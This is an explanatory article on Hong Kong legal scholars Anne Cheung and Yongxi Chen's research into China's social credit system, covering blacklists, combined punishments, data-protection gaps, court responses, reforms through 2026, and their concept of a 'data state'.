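# University of Hong Kong research on China's social credit system and the "data state"

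## China's social credit system and the Hong Kong scholars who studied it

China's social credit system is a set of government programmes that record whether people and organisations meet their legal and contractual obligations, and some moral ones, and attach consequences to the record. It took its present shape in June 2014, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014–2020). The Outline aimed to have in place by 2020 common standards for social credit, an evaluation system covering the whole of society through shared data, and working arrangements to reward the trustworthy and punish the untrustworthy. Ministries, courts, provinces and cities each built parts of the system under their own rules. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report from MERICS, a China research institute in Berlin, describes the outcome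 as a "system of systems".

Anne S.Y. Cheung and Yongxi (Clement) Chen, legal scholars then at the University of Hong Kong (HKU), began writing about the system around 2017, while officials were still developing it.

### The authors and their method

Cheung studied law at HKU, Toronto, London and Stanford, and worked for years on press freedom, privacy and online shaming before turning to social credit. The Community Legal Information Centre, an HKU website that Cheung helps to lead, lists Cheung as an emeritus professor, though the university's faculty page, *Prof. Anne Cheung*, still gives the title of professor. Chen earned a doctorate at HKU, was a postdoctoral fellow there when the two wrote their first article on social credit, and later became a research assistant professor. Chen is now a lecturer in law at the Australian National University and a visiting fellow of HKU's Law and Technology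 Centre. Chen works mainly on public law, which governs the state's own powers, and has advised on drafting local Chinese legislation on freedom of information. The two write in their own names, not on behalf of the Centre.

Most of this research appears in four texts. In *The Transparent Self under Big Data Profiling* (Journal of Comparative Law, dated 2017 and published in February 2018), Chen and Cheung assessed local rules on social credit data against international data protection principles. Chen's German book chapter *Die Entwicklung des Social Credit Systems* (2021) distinguishes three functions of the system and examines the legal redress people have under each. It grew out of Chen's English symposium paper *Evolution of the Social Credit System* (2019). In their best-known article, *From Datafication to Data State* (Law & Social Inquiry, 2021), Cheung and Chen argue that the system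 could help turn China into a "data state", one that governs people through their data. Chen's *Disregarding Blameworthiness, Prioritizing Deterrence* (The China Review, August 2024) is about punishment based on social credit and the erosion of individual autonomy.

Cheung and Chen work as lawyers do, reading policy documents, local legislation and court decisions, together with Chinese legal scholarship and press reports. For the 2018 article they compared the rules of Shanghai, Hangzhou, Wuhan, Wuxi, Hubei Province and other places with three principles from the guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The principles concern how an authority may collect personal data, how it may use them, and whether people can see and correct what it holds. The 2021 article covers national policy from 2014 to 2020 as it applies to citizens, leaving aside the assessment of companies and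 government bodies. They did no fieldwork and ran no statistical tests. Reading the rules is a good way to find out what officials may do with a record and whether the law gives anyone a means of stopping them. It reveals little about how often officials use these powers or whether people behave differently as a result, and on those points Cheung and Chen rely on other people's studies and the news.

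### The score that never came

Many people outside China believe that every Chinese citizen has a national score. In January 2018 even the university's own magazine, the HKU Bulletin (2018), reported that the central government was introducing a system to rate each individual's reputation on political leanings, purchases and social contacts. In their first article, Chen and Cheung similarly expected the authorities to compile scores for every citizen and business in the political, commercial, social and judicial spheres.

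They had some grounds for it. Shanghai had commissioned a credit-rating company to score 24 million residents from public records. Sesame Credit, a scheme from the internet company Alibaba, gave users scores between 350 and 950 based partly on what they bought and on how their friends spent and borrowed. But Sesame Credit was voluntary and commercial, and in 2017 the central bank declined to grant personal-credit licences to it or to the seven other firms then experimenting with such ratings.

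No national score followed. According to MERICS, the original plan never included one, and officials focused on digital files that record whether people and firms comply with the law. Mapping China's *The Social Credit System* (2019) likewise defines social credit as a record of trustworthiness, "not necessarily a score". By 2019 Chen was writing that blacklists triggered most punishments and that scoring seldom did, and the 2021 article treats scores as a local experiment. The earlier joint article's criticism of how agencies collect and share records holds whether or not a score exists, but its remarks about citizens who cannot tell what goes into their scores are less relevant now.

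At least 21 Chinese cities scored their residents in May 2019, according to Cheung and Chen, who drew on other researchers' surveys. Officials usually assign points to specific acts, deduct points for misconduct, add them for approved deeds, and sort residents into ranks by the total. Most programmes cover behaviour in public places and adherence to official moral standards as well as business dealings. The criteria for good and bad conduct vary considerably between cities. For example, Rongcheng, in Shandong Province, counts improper conduct while petitioning the authorities, and Yulin, in Shaanxi Province, counts breaches of professional ethics. High scorers mostly get modest benefits, such as faster paperwork or cheaper public services, and few programmes specify penalties for low scores.

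Cheung and Chen suspect that this caution goes back to Suining, a county in Jiangsu Province. In 2010 Suining began awarding points for good behaviour and deducting them for traffic offences and unlawful petitions to higher authorities. Good scores could speed up a promotion or a public housing application, and low scores had unpleasant consequences. The public and newspapers objected. MERICS reports that later pilots which used points to steer behaviour beyond what the law requires have ended or become voluntary.

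### How "credit" came to cover so much

The Chinese word for credit, *xinyong*, entered social credit policy through lending. In the early 2000s, the government wanted fewer loan defaults and better ways to judge borrowers, so the People's Bank of China, the central bank, oversaw the creation of a system much like a Western credit bureau. MERICS traces the policy back further, to attempts in the 1990s to get loans to rural people and small firms without documented financial histories.

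Cheung and Chen describe how the meaning of "credit" expanded three times between 2003 and 2014. Policymakers first extended it from repaying loans to keeping contracts in general. In 2007 they added business conduct that betrays the public's trust without necessarily breaching a contract, such as selling counterfeit goods or evading tax. Around this time officials began to use "credit" interchangeably with *chengxin*, a compound of the words for honesty and for keeping one's promise. In the Planning Outline of 2014, policymakers added behaviour that harms environmental health, public safety or social security, and placed "social" *chengxin* alongside the "commercial" kind.

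The two authors see no coherent aim behind the expansion of social credit beyond finance. Officials presented each step as an answer to some pressing problem. MERICS mentions food-safety scandals, pollution, labour-law violations and corruption, along with a long-standing complaint that China is a "low trust" society. Wu Jingmei's *Theory of Three-Dimension Credit* (2013) offered a way to connect these concerns. It describes credit as the sum of honesty, which earns the trust of people in general, the performance of contracts, which earns the trust of the market, and obedience to binding rules, which earns the trust of the authorities. Many authorities welcomed the idea, but a few central bank officials who had helped design the credit-reporting system questioned it.

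The wider meaning of "credit" prevailed. A national technical standard, revised in 2018, defines credit as the willingness and ability to fulfil promises, and it counts as promises the duties that the law imposes and those that society may reasonably expect. By that definition, a factory owner who neglects fire safety has broken a promise, even if the owner never made one. National policy documents define neither "credit" nor "social credit", so Cheung and Chen classify the system by what it does.

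### Three functions

Financial credit rating is the oldest function and the most familiar to an outsider. Under rules in force since 2013, the central bank regulates the business of gathering and analysing data on whether someone is likely to pay. Since 2006 it has also run a Credit Reference Center, which issues credit reports on individuals and companies. In 2014 the Center developed a scoring model similar to that of FICO, the American credit-scoring firm. This function is not clearly separate from the others, because the Center's reports also list unpaid court judgments, administrative penalties and public utility payments.

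Cheung and Chen call the second function market regulation and social governance. The National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning agency, is responsible for it. The commission and the central bank jointly lead a coordinating conference of more than forty party and state bodies. For this function, officials assess whether a person or firm has obeyed the law and carried out its duties, and they call good conduct *shouxin* (trust-keeping) and bad conduct *shixin* (trust-breaking). They use public credit information, meaning records about conduct that public bodies generate or collect, as distinct from loan and payment data. Shanghai's 2017 regulation similarly defines social credit as the state of a citizen's or organisation's compliance with legal duties and contractual commitments in social and economic life. Cheung and Chen call this kind of judgment "trustworthiness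 evaluation" and regard it as partly a way to enforce laws and regulations.

The promotion of state-endorsed values came last. In a 2011 decision, the Communist Party linked credit records with *chengxin* in the moral sense, and in 2012 it made *chengxin* one of its twelve "core socialist values". In 2016 the Party and the government jointly gave the system the task of restraining behaviour that violates those values. Cheung and Chen call this "integrity assessment" to distinguish it from judgments about obedience to the law. It focuses on lawyers, doctors, accountants and other professionals, teachers and students, and businesses that answer to industry associations. The central government wants an "integrity dossier" on each student and a credit record on each of these professionals. Chen points out that Party bodies help write the guiding principles, which brings the Party's own interpretation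 of ethical rules into the standard.

The evidence for this last function is thinner than for the other two. In 2019 Chen described the arrangements as at an early stage, and much of the evidence cited consists of instructions from the central government, with few examples of dossiers in use. MERICS reads the whole system more narrowly, as a way of tracking and enforcing existing laws and regulations without adding substantial new duties of conduct. But it includes among those regulations a growing number that restrict civic behaviour in the name of the same socialist values, so the two readings are closer than they appear.

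### Databases, codes and lists

The central bank and the planning commission also divide responsibility for the data. The bank's National Basic Database for Financial Credit Information holds what the bank considers relevant to a person's ability and willingness to pay. The commission supervises the National Credit Information Sharing Platform, which opened in 2015 and holds blacklists, redlists, administrative penalties and licences. All party and state authorities can consult the platform, as can authorised financial and social institutions. Provinces and some cities run their own platforms and pass the required records to the national one. Anyone can search for names on a public website, Credit China, which shows a selection of the records.

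Every organisation and every citizen has an eighteen-digit code that links their records. A citizen's code is the number on their resident identity card. That number is already linked to the tax, social insurance and household registration files that government agencies keep, so a clerk can match a court's record to a tax office's without guessing which of many people with the same name is meant.

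This infrastructure, which Cheung and Chen call "unitary", was more unified in design than in practice during those years. MERICS found that for various sectoral blacklists only 10 to 25 per cent of records effectively reached the central databases, and that even the best-standardised source databases were less than 90 per cent complete. In one case, a foreign company's record showed a serious offence on one official platform and nothing on another.

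These records affect people most through lists. Redlists, which name the trustworthy, at first covered law-abiding businesses in a few sectors. Between 2016 and 2018 the authorities added outstanding young volunteers and large donors to charity, and in 2019 the planning commission circulated a draft that would have added every citizen with an official honour for honesty or ethical leadership. People on a redlist can expect easier administrative procedures, advantages in public services and a better chance of winning a prize.

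A blacklist names people or firms that an authority has found to be seriously trust-breaking. The model was the Supreme People's Court's list of people who refuse to carry out court judgments, which the court formalized in 2013, a year before the Planning Outline. Tax officials copied the idea, and other regulators followed. A 2017 policy generally divides misconduct into two classes. Lesser misconduct "warrants attention" and brings closer monitoring by the regulator concerned, while more serious misconduct puts the offender on a blacklist. The criteria for each field appear mostly in memoranda of understanding, agreements between state or party bodies that also specify which restrictions follow. National authorities had issued more than fifty of these by October 2020. Blacklisting triggers combined punishments, which are restrictions that many authorities impose at once on a person or firm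 that only one of them has judged.

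## Control of records, judgments of trustworthiness and punishment

If someone does not pay a fine from a city office, the unpaid fine becomes public credit information under the local rules that Chen and Cheung examined in *The Transparent Self*. Officials in other departments can read it and may have to act on it, and the city may publish it. In a serious case, the person is blacklisted and cannot buy a high-speed train ticket. The paper finds a different legal fault at each stage, beginning with how little say the person has over the record.

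### Collection, sharing and publication

The OECD guidelines ask authorities to collect personal data lawfully and fairly and, where appropriate, with the person's knowledge or consent. Chen and Cheung found that Chinese agencies did not need a person's consent to put a record on a city's credit platform and, except in Hubei, did not have to tell the person. The local rules did forbid the platforms from collecting some sensitive data, including genetic data, fingerprints, illnesses and religious beliefs.

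Wuxi and Hubei also let their platforms gather records from industry associations, credit companies and the media. Hubei required the person's consent for records from outside the state. The researchers doubted that such a requirement achieves much, because Shanghai had adopted a similar one in 2003 and still added car rental records, overdue library notices and electricity payments to its platform without asking the people concerned.

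Under the OECD's principle on use, an authority should use data only for the purpose for which it collected them, unless the person consents or the law allows otherwise. Social credit instead relies on agencies reusing each other's records. A tax office's record, for example, is valuable to the system because a licensing office in another province can use it. By December 2016, 37 central government departments and agencies from 31 provincial-level regions had supplied records for national sharing. Local rules obliged agencies to consult such records in many decisions on licences, public contracts, subsidies and the management of civil servants. The rules gave individuals no right to object. Some required platforms to log who had viewed or changed a record, which may deter snooping but does not limit official use.

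Private companies formally faced a stricter rule, since they needed a person's authorisation to see unpublished records. Chen and Cheung doubted that Alibaba's Sesame Credit had followed it. A score was ready as soon as a user accepted the service agreement, so the company had probably processed the user's data before the user agreed. That data could include records from the Shanghai and Hangzhou platforms.

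Wuxi and Wuhan generally kept individuals' social credit records from the public, Shanghai and Hangzhou let officials decide whether to publish them, and Hubei published everything unless another law forbade it. Local agencies had tended to refuse activists' requests for penalty decisions, even though the agencies could have removed the names. For social credit, the central government told them to publish such decisions with the names included. The researchers accept that the public has an interest in knowing who sold unsafe food or defied a court. They see much less reason to expose everyone who has evaded an administrative penalty, because officials reach penalty decisions less openly and on looser evidence than judges reach theirs, and a court may later overturn them.

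The main protection was a five-year limit, after which the platform could normally no longer disclose or use a record. Some rules counted the five years from the misconduct and others from the creation of the record. But none of the local rules stopped a newspaper or a data company from keeping its own copy.

### Access, correction and the Xie case

Local rules also let people see their own records and dispute mistakes, but most of these were administrative rules, which cannot create rights that a court will enforce. Chen and Cheung counted only Shaanxi Province and the Jiangsu cities of Wuxi and Taizhou as having passed regulations that can. Even where the right of correction works, it covers only factual accuracy, as Chen noted in 2019. A person who has been fined can use it to show that the fine was someone else's, but not to argue that the official was wrong to impose it.

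National rules on open government information, in force since 2008, offered another possible route because they let people request government information about themselves. In *Xie v. Education Bureau of Rugao City*, a former primary school teacher in Rugao, Jiangsu Province, sought access to their personal file. The bureau had dismissed the teacher in 1983 for allegedly violating family planning policies, and the teacher wanted to learn how it had reached that decision. The bureau refused, citing a 1991 regulation on the files of cadres (party and state officials), which was issued jointly by a Communist Party department and the state archives and forbids people to consult their own files. In 2011 the court sided with the bureau, holding that personal files were not government information.

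Chen and Cheung argue that the court misapplied the law. The national rules define government information as whatever an agency makes or obtains in exercising its powers, which includes a personnel file held by an education bureau. These rules also rank above the 1991 regulation and are newer. But courts in Jiangsu, Shandong and Inner Mongolia blocked similar requests in 2016.

The teacher's file was not a social credit record, but the researchers say it is unclear whether the two systems will stay separate. They worry because the planned integrity dossiers on students would record cheating, unpaid loans and falsified job applications, which already go into students' personal files. If a court treated such a dossier as a personal file, the student could lose the right to see it.

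The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, filled part of this gap. It applies to state bodies as well as companies, and requires state bodies to stay within their legal powers and use only the data they need for their duties. It gives people throughout China a right to see, copy and correct their data, except where laws or administrative regulations require secrecy, and lets them sue if a request is refused. But an agency still doesn't need consent for processing that its statutory duties require, and it can withhold notice that would hinder those duties. The fined person therefore has a better claim to see the record, but still can't veto its collection or its transfer to another agency.

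### One label for unlike conduct

In *From Datafication to Data State*, Cheung and Chen call the system's evaluations "decontextualised" because officials judge different kinds of conduct on one scale of trustworthiness, without regard to setting or motive. Repaying loans, keeping promises, professional integrity and honesty are different qualities, and Cheung and Chen think it fair to assess each only where it matters. Unlike traffic penalty points, which measure one kind of conduct, the labels "trust-keeping" and "trust-breaking" ignore these differences.

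The Hong Kong researchers use the example of a person who has not paid a court judgment. Two debtors might owe the same amount, but one has lost a business and has nothing left, while the other has moved the money into a relative's account. Most people would blame only the second, but the word "untrustworthy" fits both, and readers cannot tell which debtor it describes.

The Supreme People's Court does draw this distinction when it decides whom to list. Under its rules, the main ground is that a debtor can pay but refuses. Other grounds, such as failing to report assets as ordered, do not depend on ability to pay. So the criticism applies less to the court, which can look into a debtor's circumstances, than to the railway company or school that later receives only a name.

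The label can also affect borrowing. The State Council has encouraged officials to "guide" banks and insurers to charge trust-breakers more. Most of these institutions belong to the state or answer to it, so such guidance is often binding in practice. A business owner who has broken a tourism regulation might then pay more for a loan, although the offence is a poor indicator of whether the owner repays debts. The central bank has tried to keep creditworthiness separate from moral judgments, while the planning commission wants to connect it with its broader idea of trust. Chen adds that borrowers have little recourse because citizens usually cannot challenge administrative guidance in court.

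### From one blacklist to many restrictions

Under a 2018 memorandum, people who lie at a marriage registry about being related by blood to the person they are marrying can face customs restrictions. When the civil affairs office that handles marriages finds that someone has lied, it puts them on its blacklist. The entry goes to the national platform, where a computer matches the person's name and identity number against other agencies' records. The customs authority learns of the match and bars the person from registering a company as an "authorised economic operator", a status that gives trusted traders easier clearance.

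The system's rules require each authority to recognise the others' findings, so customs decides only whether the label triggers a restriction. It does not have to ask whether the person lied, how serious the lie was, or whether it has any bearing on imports. Cheung and Chen call this "semi-automated" punishment. Officials still make the original finding, and the computer only matches lists. In the 2021 article, Cheung and Chen found that only the financial rating function used big data analytics, and only to a limited extent.

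Of the 51 national memoranda counted in the research, 45 strengthen the enforcement of laws by administrative authorities, so the technique that began with court judgments now mostly serves regulators. The research is less critical of the original use. *From Datafication to Data State* acknowledges that publishing the names of judgment defaulters greatly eased a decades-old problem in Chinese civil justice, and that the wider system has improved the enforcement of many other rules. Chen likewise reports that restrictions on court debtors are widely considered legitimate, because they derive from the courts' power to enforce their rulings.

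The train ban shows the problem with this wider use. Courts first imposed it on debtors. In 2018, a notice from the planning commission, the national railway company and six other authorities extended it to others, including people punished for smoking on trains and managers of hospitals or pharmacies that had broken their agreements with the social security system. Cheung and Chen question whether these people are equally to blame or did similar harm. The ban also has some connection to smoking on a train, but it is hard to see its connection to a pharmacy's breach of a social security agreement.

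Some restrictions affect people who have done nothing wrong. The memorandum on judgment defaulters bars their children from expensive private schools, and courts in some cities have advised schools to check applicants' parents against the list of defaulters. Officials reply that debtors should not shelter money in school fees while creditors go unpaid. That is a reason to stop the parent from spending the money, but the researchers object that the rule ignores the child's right to education. They compare it to the "guilt by kinship" of the political campaigns of the 1950s to 1970s, and point out that modern Chinese law holds people liable only for their own acts.

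They doubt that better drafting would make combined punishments proportionate. When an official sets a fine, the law at least requires the official to consider how serious the offence was. Combined punishments are based on the label of trust-breaking, which disregards that assessment, and they deter by restricting parts of life that the original penalty did not affect. Shanghai and Henan have told officials to match restrictions to the circumstances and harm of the misconduct, but the authors think this can do little while the label remains the trigger.

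Chen also argues that many of the restrictions in the memoranda are in substance administrative penalties or conditions for a licence, which only laws or regulations may create, and the memoranda are neither.

### How courts responded

Chen reviewed cases up to 2019 and found that judges were willing to enforce procedure but reluctant to go further. Courts in Wuhan and Hangzhou struck down measures because the agency had made a procedural error or failed to cite a legal basis. In 2017 a Beijing court held that public naming was not an administrative penalty, and courts tended to deny people notice or a hearing before officials published their names. No court had considered in a reported decision whether a combined punishment was relevant or proportionate to the misconduct.

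Marianne von Blomberg and Haixu Yu, researchers in Chinese law at the University of Cologne, independently reached similar conclusions. They write that courts regularly refuse to classify social credit sanctions as administrative punishments (*A new paper by Marianne von Blomberg and Haixu Yu*). They add that it can be hard to know whom to sue. In Jiangsu, a construction bureau blacklisted a company for not paying migrant workers, and another agency then barred the company from public tenders. The company sued the bureau, but the court said it had sued the wrong agency.

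Both studies discuss Lianfa, a construction company that a housing authority in Sanming, Fujian Province, had sanctioned based on local policy documents. Lianfa won at first instance, but the appeal court reversed the decision. Von Blomberg and Yu report that the appeal court stressed the need to perfect the mechanisms for disciplining trust-breakers. They also found that some plaintiffs won. A court in Deyang, for example, ordered an agency to delete a negative record because it had not given the plaintiff notice and a chance to respond. But even a successful lawsuit may come too late, since other websites and newspapers can keep the information after the agency removes it.

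### Chen's argument about blame

Chen (2024), in *Disregarding Blameworthiness, Prioritizing Deterrence*, asks what could justify these sanctions. Chen treats the restrictions officials call *chengjie* as tantamount to punishments. On liberal principles, a punishment must rest on the blameworthiness of the person punished and be proportionate to the aims of retribution and deterrence. Chen regards these principles as essential to individual autonomy and argues that they have generally guided China's own reforms of punitive powers since 1980. A substantial number of social credit sanctions depart from them because they disregard blame and pursue deterrence without reliable predictions of who will offend. Chen concludes that a law formally endorsing the sanctions would not solve this problem. The state would have to give up the decontextualised idea of trustworthiness and respect people's capacity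 to understand and choose what they do.

Autonomy is relevant because people who are punished only for blameworthy choices can avoid punishment by choosing differently, while a debtor with no money cannot avoid being punished for failing to pay.

The most disputable premise is that these measures are punishments, which Chinese courts usually deny. A defender could say that a travel ban puts pressure on a debtor, as freezing a bank account does, and should end when the debtor pays. This is a fair defence of banning someone who can pay, but it does not cover a debtor who has nothing, or the smoker, who cannot undo the offence.

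Chen's criticism is also limited to legislation that gives the existing sanctions a legal basis without changing the reasons for them. A statute that required officials to establish fault and to fit each restriction to the conduct would largely meet the two principles. The argument is also weaker for companies, which do not have autonomy in the sense that a person does, and von Blomberg and Yu found that companies make up the overwhelming majority of those publicly shamed.

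Chen blames two illiberal tendencies: the use of harsh punishment for social control, and a reliance on data-driven ratings that treat a statistical correlation as a moral reason. The blacklists described above give little support to the second charge, because they are based on particular infractions. The charge fits the profiling of businesses better, because the planning commission has told local governments since 2019 to help big data firms evaluate businesses.

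### Law and policy since 2020

Criticism inside China came before the reforms. In December 2019 Caixin's *China Urgently Needs Standardized Punishments for Credit Violations* (2019), an editorial in a leading business publication, noted that governments had been criticised for abusing credit punishments. A year later the State Council's General Office issued new guidelines, available in English as DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions Concerning Further Perfecting Structures to Restrain Trust-Breaking* (2020). According to China Daily's *China boosts efforts to deter bad faith* (2020), they required officials to follow the law when recording misconduct, blacklisting people and punishing them. The guidelines also told authorities to keep punishments proportionate and not to punish minor faults harshly.

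Under the guidelines, a sanction that reduces someone's rights or adds to their duties needs a basis in laws, regulations or central policy documents. This partly answers Chen's complaint about the memoranda, because agencies can no longer create such a sanction by agreement among themselves. But a policy document from the Party leadership or the State Council is not legislation either. *From Datafication to Data State*, published a year after the guidelines, treats the proportionality rule as a gesture because combined punishments remained the system's core mechanism.

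China's planning commission, the National Development and Reform Commission, has since kept two national lists, one of the records that count as public credit information and one of the permitted sanctions. It released new versions for comment in September 2022, according to China Justice Observer's *China Drafts New Catalogue of Public Credit Information* (2022), and published a draft national law on social credit that November. The law had not passed by March 2025, when the commission and the central bank issued the *National Basic Catalogue of Public Credit Information* (2025) and a new list of sanctions. Their notice cites a five-year plan and the 2020 guidelines as its authority. The commission issued the lists again in spring 2026, with 13 categories of records and 14 kinds of sanction, according to GMT8 Press' *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026).

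These lists make it easier to know what an agency may record and do, but they do not settle whether a particular person deserves a sanction, so Chen's argument about blame still applies. Some rules for individual sectors come closer to addressing that question. Under the market regulator's 2021 rules on blacklisting, officials were to weigh malice, repetition and harm, and to exempt anyone who could prove that they had not acted intentionally. These rules made fault relevant, though they put the burden of proof on the accused. New measures replaced them on 15 July 2026. LexisNexis' *SAMR Issues Administrative Measures for the List of Entities* (2026) describes a process in which the credit supervision authority acts after another authority has imposed a relatively severe penalty. Blacklisting thus remains an addition to the ordinary penalty, but minor offences should not trigger it.

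The central leadership meanwhile wants to expand the system. China Daily reported that in March 2025 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued 23 measures to build a system that covers every type of entity, follows unified rules and is deeply integrated into economic and social life. The measures are also meant to standardise sanctions and strongly protect personal data, according to China Briefing's *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*. More consistent rules would reduce the arbitrariness that Cheung and Chen describe, but applying them in more areas of life would also increase the consequences of being labelled trust-breaking.

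People and firms can sometimes shorten those consequences through "credit repair", which means getting off a blacklist or ending the publication of a record. A 2019 policy allowed repair through correcting one's conduct, offering free services or taking part in charity. Cheung and Chen doubt that unrelated good works restore trust, and note that richer people can more easily afford them. The planning commission issued new repair rules in November 2025, and *Corporate Reputation in China* (2025), a note for businesses by the law firm CMS, gives their effective date as 1 April 2026. Some local programmes keep the original record and add a note explaining the repair, which von Blomberg and Yu consider a promising answer to the lasting harm of public shaming. But repair is meant for those who admit misconduct, so someone blacklisted by mistake still has to persuade the agency or a court of the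 error.

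## The "data state" and the "data self"

Blacklists and shared records already restrict what some people in China can do. In *From Datafication to Data State*, Cheung and Chen say such a system could lead to a "data state", a model of governance in which the state comprehensively monitors, evaluates and controls people through datafication, leaving them little room to defend their autonomy. Datafication means turning people, objects and practices into digital data. Every modern state does some of this, as when a tax office records incomes, so whether a state fits the definition depends on how much of life the data cover and how far people can resist what officials do with them.

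A data state has two features. The state can monitor and judge nearly every part of a citizen's life, and the citizen's "data self" dominates their "bio-self". The data self is the identity a system generates for someone entirely from data, and the bio-self is the same person's identity as a natural person. The data self dominates when officials treat someone according to their record, and the person starts living in ways that keep it clean. One feature can exist without the other. For example, a debtor on the court's blacklist cannot board a plane because of a single entry, even if the state knows little else about them.

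### Related ideas

In 1987, the privacy researcher Roger Clarke wrote of "dataveillance", the systematic use of personal data systems to investigate or monitor what people do or communicate. The sociologists Zygmunt Bauman and David Lyon later used "liquid surveillance" for monitoring that has spread into everyday life, where tracking by companies and by government agencies is hard to tell apart. Shoshana Zuboff uses "surveillance capitalism" for an economic system in which companies record behaviour, analyse it and sell the results, mostly for advertising. Advertisers want to know what people will buy and have little interest in whether they are honest. In a data state, the government also decides what counts as good conduct, judges people by that standard and rewards or penalises them accordingly.

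The data self also resembles other concepts. Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson described a "data double" assembled from the fragments of information that separate surveillance systems hold about a person. John Cheney-Lippold's "algorithmic identity" is a category that software infers, for example when a marketing company guesses a person's gender from the websites they visit. One person can have several of these identities, and some may be wrong. Cheung and Chen's data self is a single profile that the state deliberately compiles, updates and ties to an identity number. An advertiser's wrong guess about someone's age has little effect, but a wrong entry on a blacklist affects the person's dealings with every agency that consults it.

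### The argument

Cheung and Chen start with the concept of credit, which is elastic enough for the state to treat almost any conduct as a sign of trustworthiness. The 2014 Planning Outline even includes "online trustworthiness", which depends on whether people's posts meet official standards. In 2019 the internet regulator circulated draft rules on users who seriously breach trust.

They also argue that people can hardly avoid being monitored. Under the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, people must register phone SIM cards, internet access and online accounts in their real names, and service providers must give the authorities user data. Most people in cities pay by phone, which leaves a record of how they spend their time and money. The planning commission has signed agreements with companies that contribute their clients' credit data to its national database.

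Officials also come to depend on the record for decisions beyond granting licences and contracts. Some cities have connected social credit to "grid management", in which officials divide neighbourhoods into small areas to collect information about residents, provide services and spot threats to social stability. In those cities, the agencies policing an area automatically receive its residents' credit records.

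People can game the system by concentrating on the few things that most improve their record. Cheung and Chen's example is Shouguang, a city in Shandong Province, which linked social credit to Study and Strengthen the Nation, a smartphone app for ideological training. Users earned points by reading set materials and doing well in quizzes, and could exchange them for lower interest rates on loans from local banks. This gave borrowers a good reason to take the quizzes, even though a quiz score is a poor guide to whether someone will repay a loan. Businesses that contributed to the app could be rated more trustworthy.

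Cheung and Chen report that the app had more than 210,000 users by May 2020 and think this probably reflects people's eagerness to improve their credit profiles. The figure is weak evidence for that, because it does not show how many users wanted a loan or would have used the app anyway. Elsewhere, residents showed little enthusiasm for credit points. MERICS found that about 5 per cent of people in Xiamen and 15 per cent in Hangzhou had activated an account in their city's voluntary scheme, and that fewer used it regularly.

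According to Cheung and Chen, even people who do well under the system do not escape it, because the state can change the rules. They borrow the philosopher Ian Hacking's idea of a "looping effect", in which a classification changes how people behave and their new behaviour leads officials to redraw the classification. For instance, if everyone in a city earned points from quizzes, officials could give quizzes less weight. As people put more effort into their data selves, they depend more on whoever sets the criteria. But officials can also loosen the rules. The Wire China's *The Grand Experiment* (2023) reports that Rongcheng, which had scored residents on 391 indicators, made participation voluntary and dropped the penalties for low scores after the central government restricted such schemes.

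Cheung and Chen conclude that China will become a data state if officials fully integrate the system's three functions (financial rating, regulation and the promotion of values) and connect them to other data-driven programmes. They are inconsistent about how likely this outcome would be. They write in their introduction that the system "may" turn China into a data state, and later that it is "likely" to. Gaps in today's system do not refute this conditional prediction, but they are relevant to its premises, most of which describe conditions in 2021.

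### How far officials can stretch "credit"

Officials quickly added new offences during the pandemic. In early 2020 many provinces decided to blacklist people who hid their contact with suspected patients or evaded quarantine. MERICS reports that some cities blacklisted people for not wearing a mask. The city of Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" by posting a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected patient. In a dispute unrelated to the pandemic, officials in Inner Mongolia threatened to blacklist parents who withdrew their children from schools with compulsory Mandarin teaching.

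Opposition stopped some of these extensions. During the pandemic, Hangzhou proposed to rate residents' health from 0 to 100, deducting 1.5 points for drinking 200 millilitres of alcohol and adding one point for sleeping seven and a half hours. According to The Wire China, the authorities backed down within four days after a public outcry. Wang Lu, a former central bank official who had worked on credit rating, complained that local officials were dumping all their governance problems into personal credit.

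The central government then required a legal basis for penalties, and provinces followed. Adam Knight, a researcher at Leiden University, studied Jiangsu Province's system in detail. His *Trust is good, control is better* (2025) explains that under regulations that took effect there in January 2022, an agency can call conduct untrustworthy only if the law provides for it and an official ruling or decision supports the finding. Local officials therefore no longer have almost unlimited discretion over what counts as untrustworthy.

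The best reply is that the leadership imposed these limits on its subordinates and can relax them. Chen told The Wire China that many laws now include the ambiguous notion of trustworthiness, which gives the Party and the State Council a mechanism to use "when they consider it necessary or convenient". Requiring a legal basis also protects people only as far as the law itself does. For example, if the law forbids a kind of speech, an agency can record that speech as trust-breaking and still follow the new rules.

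### Aims and capabilities

Cheung and Chen, who rely heavily on official plans, write that the system appeared to have met its institutional and infrastructural targets by the end of 2020, but MERICS considers one of the Planning Outline's central goals unmet because of gaps in data-sharing. Paper records were one obstacle. As late as 2023, an official collecting data in Shandong said many departments complained that someone would have to type theirs in.

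The size of the databases is a poor guide to what the state knows. According to Knight, Jiangsu's credit centre had 5.6 billion pieces of information on individuals and files on almost 64 million citizens by the end of 2020, or nearly ninety pieces each. But MERICS found at most one or two pieces of real credit data per resident in the cities that the government had chosen as models. Much of the rest was low-quality or irrelevant to credit.

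Knight's figures suggest that officials relied on these records more for businesses than for citizens. Between 2015 and 2020, Jiangsu's credit centre reviewed 232,500 businesses for purposes such as public tenders and checked the files of 828 candidates for civil service posts. Provincial departments also queried the database 14.7 million times, a total that does not separate people from firms.

### Matching names and drawing inferences

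"Semi-automated" punishment only matches people against lists that officials have compiled, whereas algorithmic inference produces a judgment that no official has made. For example, software might use someone's purchases and contacts to estimate how likely they are to default on a loan. By Cheung and Chen's own account, the system made little use of such inference, and only in financial rating.

MERICS goes further and calls social credit the "least digitised" of China's technology-driven monitoring programmes. Some cities kept their records in Excel worksheets. The Living Library's *Panopticon Reborn*, by contrast, calls the system the "world's most advanced prototype of a regime of algorithmic regulation". The disagreement is partly about what "algorithmic" means. A program that checks every train passenger against a blacklist follows an algorithm, but it produces no new information about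 the passenger.

Cheung and Chen have a good answer to the complaint that the technology is primitive. The data self can dominate without any inference, because a blacklist entry stops a debtor however simple the software is. This supports the second feature of a data state much better than the first. Matching can spread the consequences of a recorded offence, but it cannot give the state a comprehensive view of people's lives. It also affects relatively few people. In 28 model cities, MERICS counted just over 700,000 blacklisted people and companies, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the population.

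China has since begun using inference to regulate companies. The Wire China describes a system in which the State Administration for Market Regulation uses government data and online opinion to estimate how likely a company is to break the rules. High-risk companies face more inspections instead of punishment. The regulator tried the system in Shandong in 2021 and planned to extend it nationwide by 2025. The system makes similar profiling of citizens easier to imagine, though extra inspections are a much milder consequence than a travel ban.

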